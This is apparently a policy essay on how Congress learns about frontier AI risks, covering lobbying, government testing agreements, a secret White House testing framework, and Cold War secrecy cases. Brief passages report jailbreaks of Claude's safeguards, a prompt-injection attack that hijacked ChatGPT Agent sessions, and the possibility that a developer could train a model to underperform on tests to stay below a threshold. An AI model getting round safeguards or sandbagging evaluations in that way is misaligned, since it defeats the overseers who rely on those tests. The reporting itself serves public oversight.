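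Schumer's forum on long-term risk included both sides of the debate. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher worried about AI, took part alongside Andrew Ng, an investor and computer scientist who has long dismissed fears of AI catastrophe. But with 17 guests and two hours, each guest would have averaged only about seven minutes even if no senator spoke. Sanders's three speakers had up to 20 minutes each. A briefing with three or four speakers who disagree, an hour or two of questions and a published transcript would combine the better features of both events and cost almost nothing.

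Two days before Sanders's briefing, Schumer asked for a classified session in which administration officials, unlike the participants in his own forums, would tell all senators how the government tests frontier models, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Officials can report results that neither companies nor outside critics would volunteer. Schumer gave no date for the session in his statement.

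### What researchers know about capture

For the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about which policy outcomes would count as industry capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others.

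Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers take up, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, and information management, meaning control over what policymakers learn, in nine. The social status of people in the industry and influence over the media each came up in seven.

These counts show which channels worried informed people, not how often those channels worked. A visible channel, such as a famous executive at a Senate forum, may come up more often than an effective but hidden one. The interviews also predate the 2026 briefings, so they reflect an earlier period, when companies were less likely to have alarming results to show.

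Some of the best evidence from 2026 comes from news reports. In September, Semafor reported that AI laboratories and public advocacy groups were giving congressional staff comments on the unpublished draft of the bipartisan Senate bill. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, identified OpenAI as the talks' strongest supporter. The public could not read the draft, so it could not judge whether OpenAI's support was a sign of capture.

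Regulatory capture is hard to prove even when the text is available. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed a demanding test in the 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. A researcher should state what the public interest requires, in terms others can dispute, then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry sought the shift and plausibly caused it.

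The Insight Forums do not clearly pass that test. Industry asked for the funding that the roadmap recommended, but Schumer may have wanted it anyway, and many academics also favored public research money. The failed bills are also weak evidence that industry got its way, because Microsoft had endorsed one of the two election bills that Fischer blocked.

### Lobbying as a subsidy

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. People usually think of lobbying as either exchange, in which the lobbyist offers campaign money or other support for a vote, or persuasion, in which the lobbyist offers information that changes the legislator's mind. Under either account, lobbyists would instead concentrate on legislators who are undecided or mildly opposed, since there is little point in buying or arguing for a vote they already have.

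Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in their 2006 paper *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbying helps legislators do more work on an issue without changing their views. Legislators care about many issues but have limited time and staff. Lobbyists supply policy research, political intelligence and labor, such as drafting, so work on their issue takes less of the legislator's own time and staff, and more of it gets done.

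Suppose an office has 40 hours a week to divide between AI and housing, and each hour produces one unit of progress on either. If lobbyists match every hour the office spends on AI with an hour of their own work, the office could achieve up to 80 units on AI but still at most 40 on housing. If it cares about both, it will normally achieve more on AI than before, even though its views haven't changed. Lobbyists would not give the same help to an opponent, who might use it against them.

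Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist fits Anthropic's May 2026 demonstration to the House committee fairly well, because the demonstration gave vivid material to several members who already agreed with the company. The laboratories' comments on the Senate draft are a subsidy of labor. Sanders's briefing also fits, because three experts gave their time to a senator who had already chosen his policy. The account applies to advocacy groups as much as to companies, and it doesn't treat the help as corrupt.

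The danger is that some causes get far more help than others. A consumer group can comment on a draft bill but cannot show senators an unreleased model. Over time, legislators may make progress on the problems companies help with and neglect the rest, while sincerely believing in everything they do.

The information shared in a briefing may also matter less than the relationship between developer and legislator. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found in a 2014 paper, *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, that when politicians moved to committees covering new subjects, lobbyists connected to them tended to switch to those subjects too. If lobbyists mainly sold expertise, more of them would have stayed with the subjects they knew.

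Researchers studying the effects of a private briefing should therefore look at more than votes. A briefing that persuaded senators would lead some to change their stated positions, while one that subsidized their work would lead them to introduce more bills, ask more questions and write more letters on the subject without changing their positions. The partial attendance lists in Miller's tracker would allow a rough comparison for 2023, though senators who chose to attend were probably already more interested in AI.

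## Government testing agreements and the unpublished White House framework

A senator who trusts neither a company's demonstration nor its critics' warnings could ask a government laboratory that has used the model. The United States and Britain each have one. Their staff can try things the developer would not have chosen to show, but a legislator learns the results only if the laboratory publishes them or an official chooses to share them.

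### The agreements of August 2024

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute would study the models' abilities and risks with the companies and suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

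The agreements were voluntary, and the institute did not publish their text when it announced them. The announcement left out how many days the testers would have, whether they would get a version with the safeguards removed, and whether a company could object to what the testers wanted to publish. A legislator would have needed those terms to judge how independent the testing was.

Britain had set up its own institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. That agreement was also voluntary, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had yet to provide early access. In May the British institute published results for five models that were already public, and found all five highly vulnerable to simple jailbreaks. It identified the models only by color, so readers could not tell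 which company's safeguards were weakest.

The two institutes' joint reports later that year were more useful because they named the models and gave scores. They covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The American testers found that o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best model they tested it against. Claude had solved 32.5 percent. The American testers also got around Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

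Accounts of Anthropic's Mythos demonstration in May 2026 lack facts of this kind. The o1 report showed that the model failed more than half of the challenges, and it let readers compare the model with its rivals. But the o1 report came out about two weeks after the model's release and the Claude report four weeks after, so neither could inform a public debate about whether to release the models. The testers also cautioned that their time was limited and their findings were preliminary.

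Testing can also change a product. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a tool that operates websites for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks an agent's instructions could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. The company apparently hadn't known about this attack, so it presumably would not have demonstrated it to Congress.

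### Fewer public results

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so this brought the total to five. As in 2024, outsiders knew more about the purpose of the agreements than about their terms.

About five weeks later, CAISI, which had just gained access to more companies' models, was ordered to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, linked the order to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

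Some of the center's public work had served the administration's aims. In 2025 it had published a comparison with American models that was unflattering to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. *CAISI Letter* (2026), published by Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised the center for showing "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compared with American ones. The letter cited the Journal's report on the new restrictions. Those restrictions had also taken a source away from members who wanted evidence that America was ahead.

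By November the center had no permanent leader and a budget of about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Commerce Department had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, leaving the head of the center's parent institute as acting director.

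The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that the president had signed an order on September 29 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The change in who supervised the center was more important. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center.

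Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the center more attention and money, which it needed. Both could happen. A well-funded laboratory inside the White House might test models better than a neglected one at Commerce and still report less to Congress, because the president's lawyers can more easily claim executive privilege over advice to the White House than over a laboratory's test scores.

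The same article contrasts AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash vehicles with dummies inside and publish the data. The comparison is fair except for the details of hacking attacks, which CAISI's 2024 reports had left out while still giving scores.

### How the June order works

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a separate testing channel, led mainly by security agencies. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role.

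The order has them develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a company can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
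- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The period of up to 30 days ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before customers do. A company could offer a single day and still comply with the order. The order also prohibits using this section of the order to require a license or approval for new models.

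The threshold depends only on hacking ability. A model would not be covered just because it was unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon or often ignored its instructions. The agencies may examine such problems anyway, but a legislator who hears that a model was not covered does not learn whether it has any of them.

The White House order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", without mentioning Congress. It also makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Companies might refuse to hand over models without those terms. The terms could give an official a reason to refuse to answer a legislator's question. However, an agency's promise to a company does not by itself override a committee's power to demand documents.

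The NSA, one of the three lead agencies, had already tested Mythos against classified systems. CISA, another of the three, had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, and had no Senate-confirmed leader. The NSA's director also makes the final decision on the threshold. The NSA's judgment therefore seems likely to count most, and the agency is the hardest of the three for ordinary members of Congress to question.

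The order's text is public, so the Congressional Research Service could explain it to members of Congress. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did so on July 9. The service could not do the same for the framework that the order produced, because the framework is unpublished.

### The framework that only companies have read

On August 3, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would begin using it. On August 4, officials went over it with industry staff. Three people familiar with the discussions said the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

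The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, said Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia were among the companies that would know the details of the White House testing framework. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The framework differs from every other case of secrecy described so far because companies read the government's rules for reviewing them while most legislators, as far as the public record shows, could not. When Anthropic showed Mythos to a House committee, the developer and some legislators knew things that the public did not. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described a text that only a select group of companies would know.

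Officials have cited security for related decisions. The order classifies the hacking tests, and the pause in CAISI's reports followed worries about misuse. These decisions suggest a reasonable case for keeping part of the framework secret. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. A foreign government that knew the threshold would learn which abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and perhaps which ones it can't yet defend against.

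Developers have the most reason to game the tests, and they get to read the framework. If it includes the test questions, withholding it from the public doesn't stop developers from using them. If it doesn't include the questions, much of it is probably procedure, such as how a company applies, who reviews the model and what happens when officials and a developer disagree. Publishing those parts would give an attacker very little.

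Secrecy may also help large companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the text published. Smaller laboratories were also unhappy, and critics told Fortune that Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start (Nolan, 2026). The order gives this complaint some support, because a company that receives a covered model early can repair its software before its competitors. This makes the criteria for choosing trusted partners commercially valuable.

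None of this proves that the large companies wrote the rules for themselves. The order told agencies to design the framework with developers, and officials writing a voluntary procedure would reasonably ask companies whether they would take part. But legislators can't compare the companies' comments with the final text to see which requests officials accepted.

### What companies changed at the government's request

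The publicly known requests, such as those behind the limited first release of GPT-5.6 and the limits on access to Mythos, mostly concern who could use a model and when. The NSA's reported slowing of unreleased models suggests there were other requests.

After the June export controls on Anthropic's models, a developer could reasonably expect trouble if it declined even a voluntary request from the same administration. The word "voluntary" is therefore a poor guide to how much control officials have. Outsiders can't measure that control either, because neither side has to record or publish requests.

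Such a record could help legislators decide whether to require companies to make the changes testers ask for. A law like that might add little if testers often ask for changes and companies always agree, but it would matter a great deal if companies sometimes refuse.

### Models held back from British testers

The British institute offered a partial way around American secrecy because it answers to a different government and American legislators can read whatever it publishes. It also has the larger budget.

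On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Politico's sources were a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter. It is unclear whether the companies agreed or how long the wait would be.

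The stated reason makes some sense. If a model can find flaws in American government networks, every additional group with access creates another chance of theft or misuse. But Britain is an unusually close intelligence partner, and the NSA later told British officials about the cryptography findings. The motive therefore seems more likely to have been a wish to fix the flaws first than distrust of Britain.

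The request would most harm the British institute's value as a second opinion. In 2024 the two governments tested the same models over roughly the same period and reported both teams' results jointly. If American officials go first and ask for changes, British testers may receive a different model from the one the Americans examined, which would make any disagreement between their results harder to interpret. A short wait would still leave time for a British test before release, but a long one might not.

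At the end of 2024, a member of Congress could compare a developer's claims with results published by two government laboratories, one American and one British. By the fall of 2026, the American laboratory had stopped publishing, and the British one might have to wait for the Americans to finish.

### Auditors whom the companies will hire

The administration responded to public alarm with an agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which six developers signed on September 29, when Trump met with technology executives at the White House. The agreement centered on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the result as continued self-regulation.

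House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the lunch. Afterward he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and promised further deliberation but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when asked why people should trust the executives to regulate themselves.

The pact had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to do:

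| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors could become useful new witnesses for Congress. They may see internal records that a government tester with 30 days and a copy of the model would not, such as those showing the early warning signs inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

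But each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company happy. Even METR, which was unpaid, felt some of that pressure when it investigated OpenAI. Financial auditors face a similar conflict, which is one reason the United States has a public body to inspect their work. None of the AI pact's published deadlines provides for a similar body.

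The timetable is also a little backward, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards that an auditor would presumably check. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and none of the listed commitments involves publishing one or giving it to Congress. The December dates therefore make it possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not what the auditor found. The Associated Press found in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

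### Congress's attempts to see the framework

In August, soon after CAISI stopped publishing its reports, members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News.

Schumer made the most ambitious request on September 14, when he asked for a classified briefing of all senators. He wanted officials to explain the unpublished framework and how they assess severe risks. He also asked how they were keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and how they would protect hospitals, water systems, election systems and other services from AI-enabled attacks.

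A classified session would suit the NSA's test results, which members need and the public probably can't have in full. It would suit the framework less well, because officials had already gone over that text with company staff. If they didn't need security clearances to read it, senators shouldn't have needed a classified room. Putting everything in one classified briefing would also have left senators unsure which parts they could repeat, as Warner's remark about Mythos showed.

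It is unclear whether the administration ever gave the briefing. If it did, senators could not easily share what they learned. The framework was still secret on October 6, when Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators had written to administration officials about the industry's influence on it. They were right to ask, since even a published framework would not show who had asked for which provisions. Officials could have answered by releasing the companies' written comments, with any technical secrets removed.

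Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and in September received 132 pages from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of it redacted. The pages showed little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that keeping the terms among a few powerful people invites corruption, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent.

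The National Cyber Director's office later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Congress has stronger rights to information than Protect Democracy. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. Agencies generally apply this rule to a chamber or to a committee acting through its chair, and treat a lawmaker writing alone much like a member of the public. That put Schumer and the two letter writers in a weak position while Republicans ran the committees. From January, Democratic chairs will be able to issue formal demands and subpoenas, though the White House can still claim executive privilege and fight them for months.

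The president has also made it harder for committees to go to the companies instead. On November 20 he ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their "communications or work with the executive branch". They must also withhold communications that officials consider privileged (Higham, 2026, *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress*). A contractor that disobeys could lose its contracts and its eligibility for new ones. The order also applies to subcontractors, according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026).

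Several frontier developers have had federal contracts. If a committee asked one of them what government testers found in its model, the order would apparently apply. It would not apply to a question about the developer's own tests, at least on the wording Higham quotes. A company could therefore be free to give Congress a flattering demonstration of its model but have to consult the White House before describing government testers' findings about it.

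Legislators therefore have little access to the most valuable part of a testing agreement, the results of hands-on testing by someone other than the developer. The June order does not require anyone to report those results to them, and Warner's attempt to pass a mandatory testing bill failed in September when Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Even a short confidential notice to the relevant committees, listing each model tested, the dates, and any changes officials requested, would let members prepare questions before a company briefed them.

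## Two secret weapons programs: the X-ray laser and the A-12 aircraft

When the government pays for a technology, its officials can demand access they lack with a private AI developer. They can read cost reports, send auditors into the factory and order an inquiry. In the 1980s they had all these powers over two secret weapons programs, a laser powered by a nuclear bomb and a stealth aircraft for the Navy. Senior officials still received accounts of both that proved far too optimistic, and the Defense Secretary repeated one to Congress.

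### A laser powered by a bomb

The X-ray laser was a design for destroying Soviet missiles from space. A nuclear explosion would flood thin rods with energy, and before the blast destroyed the rods, each would fire a beam of X-rays at a different missile. The idea worked in an underground test in November 1980, according to Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser*. A plan that leaked to the press a few months later had about 50 rods around one bomb, and outside observers doubted that anyone could aim them all at moving targets hundreds or thousands of kilometers away.

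Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the University of California ran for the Department of Energy, developed the X-ray laser. The laser's best-known supporter was Edward Teller, who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb and helped found the laboratory. Roy Woodruff, who headed nuclear weapons design there, was responsible for the laser program.

On December 22, 1983, six days after another successful test, Teller wrote to President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth. Teller said that three measurements from the test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering, according to *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress.

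Woodruff drafted a correction within a week. He wanted to call the agreement "solid qualitative" instead. Livermore's scientists predicted each test's results with computer models and took a close match as a sign that they understood the device's physics. "Quantitative" agreement meant a close match and "qualitative" agreement a looser one, but GAO found no agreed number that separated the two. Woodruff also wanted to say that the laser was not ready for engineering and that nobody had yet established a military use for it. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff did not send it.

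Teller went further on December 28, 1984, when he wrote to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, and Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, about a much brighter version of the laser called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one laser module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the Soviet Union's entire land-based missile force, if the missiles flew into its field of view. Super-Excalibur was then mostly theoretical, and Livermore had not tried it in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted a reply to Nitze calling such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely," but Batzel again preferred that he not send it.

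In April 1985 Teller's colleague Lowell Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA. Wood relied partly on test results that Livermore found to be wrong and corrected that summer. Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey, and in October he resigned his post.

### How far Livermore silenced Woodruff

Batzel stopped Woodruff's letters but not all his contact with officials. Woodruff gave Keyworth his correction at a brief meeting in February 1984, and a year later he spent about two hours with Nitze going through Teller's letter in detail. He never gave his views to McFarlane or Casey, the other two main recipients.

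Woodruff left Nitze nothing in writing, so Nitze could reread Teller's claims but not the rebuttal. The missing letters also made the dispute harder to investigate, because GAO relied on documents wherever it could and did not try to establish what either side had said aloud. George Dacey, one of two physicists who reviewed the matter for the Energy Department, thought Batzel had acted within his authority but conceded that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff had put more of his views in writing.

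Batzel's reasons were better for the first letter than for the second. He said that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would allow for that when reading him. Nitze was not a physicist, so this reasoning was weaker for him. Batzel objected to the Nitze letter mainly because Woodruff had discussed funding in it, which was supposed to go through the Energy Department's budget process. He had no problem with Woodruff's comments on the laser, so he could have asked Woodruff to cut the discussion of funding and send the rest.

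### What GAO concluded

The dispute became public in October 1987, when a group of scientists, most of whom opposed Reagan's missile defense program, released a grievance letter that Woodruff had written to the university. Woodruff told reporters they would "never know" which statements he objected to, because the information was "legitimately classified" (*Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says*, Los Angeles Times, 1987). Representative George Brown, a California Democrat, asked GAO to investigate. GAO gave him a classified briefing in February 1988 and published an unclassified version that June.

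GAO's findings mostly helped the laboratory. The laboratory's official representatives, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he complained about. In a January 1984 memorandum to Keyworth and others, Woodruff wrote that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions", though he added that scientists needed more experiments before they could judge whether a weapon was feasible. His description of the measurements was, if anything, stronger than Teller's phrase. The laboratory's official estimates of when the original laser would reach its brightness goal also broadly supported Teller's, although they assumed funding that never came. Livermore scientists who knew the program disagreed about whether Teller's and Wood's statements were accurate.

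This counts fairly strongly against Woodruff's complaint about the 1983 letter. It is much weaker evidence that Teller was right, because GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard without checking them and did not decide whether either side was correct. If everyone at Livermore had been too optimistic, GAO would have found little wrong by this method.

GAO did not compare the claim of a desk-sized weapon with the laboratory's official statements, but it did find testimony about the claim. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in February 1986, Batzel was asked whether any data supported it. He answered that there were "no data at this stage of the game which would support that", though he later told GAO that no data refuted it either. By asking directly, Congress got much of the correction that Woodruff had been unable to send Nitze in writing a year earlier.

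Woodruff's own statements also became less cautious as he addressed outside audiences. In an internal draft from early 1985, he wrote that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". He did not send that version to the Energy Department. The letter he sent instead noted that the physics might prove more difficult than that of the earlier design. On February 13 he presented the Super-Excalibur brightness goal to a Senate working group on missile defense, without a date for reaching it. GAO does not report whether he told the senators about his doubts.

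The Energy Department's other reviewer, John Foster, was a former director of Livermore. He reported that the officials who heard from Teller and Wood did not feel misled and saw them as similar to other advocates of "visionary" technology. This suggests that experienced officials discounted what they heard. But people often don't know when they have been misled, and those who find out have reason not to say so.

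Some members of Congress thought GAO had been too kind. Representative Pete Stark, a California Democrat, asked for a retraction, and GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*. It told Stark that some of the Livermore scientists might since have changed their opinions, but that it had "accurately reported what we were told at the time". The Scientist also reported that a House committee under John Dingell was looking into allegations of a whitewash.

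Later tests contradicted Teller's claims. Hecht recounts that a test in December 1985 showed the beam was dimmer than scientists had thought, and that attempts to focus it failed. Underground tests continued until 1992, but the program never produced a weapon. Several members of Congress had received a more sober view in classified briefings in the spring of 1986, when GAO told them that the laser was a research program "with many unresolved issues" and that Livermore's scientists had questioned the accuracy of some of their own data (GAO 1986).

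### The laboratory's defense

Paul Brown, who led an arms control office at Livermore, defended its independence in Physics and Society (1989), a newsletter of the American Physical Society. He noted that Livermore analysts had found flaws in every proposed basing scheme for the MX missile while their colleagues were designing its warhead. In 1987, six members of Congress asked the laboratory to let Ray Kidder, a physicist and internal critic, study whether existing nuclear weapons would stay reliable with little or no testing. The director agreed, and the weapons program wrote its own study with different conclusions, so Congress could compare the two.

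Brown's example is a good one, but it depended on the members knowing that Kidder existed. Few legislators could have known to ask for Woodruff in 1985, when his disagreement with Teller was still confined to the laboratory. Brown thought Woodruff was right to worry about how technical assessments reached policymakers, and suggested more internal peer review of ideas that could affect national policy.

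The university that managed the laboratory did little. In the same newsletter, the journalist Deborah Blum wrote that before the 1986 Reykjavik summit on arms control, Woodruff had warned a university vice president that the White House was receiving biased information about missile defense. The vice president acknowledged not passing the warning on. The summit then collapsed over missile defense.

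Energy Secretary John Herrington, whose department paid for the work, wanted the argument kept private. "I think all this needs to be fought out inside the lab," he said in July 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. He complained that opponents of missile defense were exploiting Woodruff. They did use his letter, but scientists had already argued about this inside the laboratory for about four years, while some of the most important people outside it heard only from Teller and Wood.

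### The Navy's A-12

The A-12 was a carrier-based stealth attack plane meant to replace the Navy's aging A-6. In January 1988 the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop it for a target price of $4.38 billion and a ceiling of $4.78 billion. The government and the companies would share any costs between those two figures, and the companies would pay anything above the ceiling. The A-12 was a special access program from the start, so strict security controls covered all its documents, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991).

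The companies had too little experience with the advanced composite materials that a stealth plane needs. They had also allowed nine months to go from design to assembly, which normally took fourteen. A Pentagon analyst said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) that the two partners seemed reluctant to share technology because they were competing for another fighter contract. By January 1991 the plane was 8,000 pounds overweight, at least $1 billion over budget and 18 months late.

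The weight was no secret inside the Pentagon, where the Navy said officials had heard about it and "reluctantly accepted" it. The cost was a different matter. At least four warnings came before June 1, 1990, when the companies formally told the Navy that they would exceed the ceiling:

| Date | Who gave the warning | Estimate | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | A Navy cost analyst | About $200 million over the ceiling | The program manager gave his superiors a lower estimate |
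| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff | $500 million over, a year late | The Navy Secretary and the Pentagon's acquisition chief disagreed, and the warning never reached the Deputy Defense Secretary |
| March 1990 | Gaylord Christle, a Pentagon cost analyst | At least $1 billion over, at least a year late | Officials mentioned the overrun at two of the Defense Secretary's briefings without stressing it |
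| May 4, 1990 | The contractors, to the program manager | Very likely over the ceiling | Navy officers did not tell the service's acquisition chief |

The Inspector General is the source for Christle's schedule estimate, which the Pentagon's research director disputed, saying that Christle had analyzed only costs.

On April 26, 1990, after a review of four aircraft programs, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that he would continue the A-12. He cut the Navy's planned purchase from 858 planes to 620, but said the A-12 would fly in early 1991 and named no obstacle to finishing development under the existing contract. On May 31 the Navy ordered the first six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the companies told the Navy that the first flight would slip again, that they could not absorb the overrun, and that the plane would not meet some of its specifications.

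The Navy assigned one of its senior lawyers, Chester Paul Beach, to find out why Cheney had not known. Beach reported in November that the companies should have disclosed the rising costs during the spring review, and that the program manager had misjudged the warning signs. He also faulted two higher-ranking officers, one for poor oversight and the other for failing to keep the Navy's acquisition chief informed. The Inspector General accepted Beach's findings and separately criticized John Betti, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, for relying on general assurances from the Navy and the companies without making them show where Christle was wrong.

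In January 1991 the Navy Secretary asked Defense Secretary Cheney for a bailout. Cheney refused, partly because nobody could tell him what finishing the plane would cost. A month earlier, the A-12 program office had estimated the total development cost at $8.4 billion, including the government's own costs, while the Pentagon's independent cost group had estimated $10.6 billion. The Navy canceled the contract on January 7, and the companies sued that June, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992).

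### Secrecy or ordinary incentives

Christle's experience is the best evidence that secrecy mattered. He first received the A-12's classified cost reports in late March 1990, although the Navy had been sending them to the Defense Secretary's office every quarter. Within a day or two he estimated the billion-dollar overrun, and he told investigators that the signs were easy to see. If he had seen the reports the previous fall, he might have given Betti months to resolve the question before Cheney testified. Instead Betti had about three weeks, and he dismissed Christle as a "new kid on the block". Christle was new to the A-12 because he had not been allowed to see its data, so the restrictions delayed his warning and made it easier to ignore.

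Security rules also gave a contractor control over its reviewers' notes. In January 1990 members of the independent cost group visited General Dynamics' plant in Fort Worth and had to leave their notes with the company, which was supposed to have them checked for secrets and forwarded. One set disappeared, and the company then decided that it had contained nothing classified. Nobody established that the lost notes contained a warning. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that the procedure appeared to follow the rules but objected to letting any contractor take charge of its overseers' notes.

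Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that secrecy kept officials who worked for Cheney and the Navy Secretary away from the project and led people to pass on information orally instead of in writing.

Officials also ignored warnings that reached them despite the secrecy. The Navy analyst and the comptroller's staff had enough access to see trouble in 1989, and Cheney was present when officials mentioned Christle's estimate. The officers who heard about the contractors' admission in May were running the program. One of them, Rear Adm. John Calvert, reportedly said that if he took the Navy's acquisition chief a problem without a solution, "he may give me a solution I may not like". The program manager, Capt. Lawrence Elberfeld, wanted to brief the acquisition chief candidly. Calvert had him cut his points to two pages, which became one, and then told him not to bring the page to the meeting.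 Elberfeld kept quiet there, even though the meeting was about buying the first production aircraft.

The companies had a financial reason to stay optimistic. The government paid them as work progressed, and those payments would shrink once an official cost projection exceeded the ceiling. Auditors later concluded that both companies had failed to use acceptable estimates in their payment requests and the government had overpaid them by $227 million. Beach thought the existing controls could have exposed the program's problems if people had used them properly.

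So ordinary incentives probably explain most of the failure. Secrecy made it worse by reducing the number of people who could object, which let a few officers and officials stop bad news from spreading. If the Pentagon had given Christle access earlier, Betti might still have dismissed him, but he would have had to do so for longer and without being able to call him a newcomer.

One check on the A-12 worked because it was outside the secret program. General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas could restrict who saw the aircraft, but they still had to file quarterly financial reports with the securities regulator. The two companies had agreed to split profits and losses about equally, yet in the summer of 1990 General Dynamics reported a $450 million loss on the A-12 to its shareholders, and McDonnell Douglas reported none. Les Aspin, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services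 Committee, noticed press reports of the mismatch and asked for the Inspector General's audit.

### What Congress must hear about special access programs

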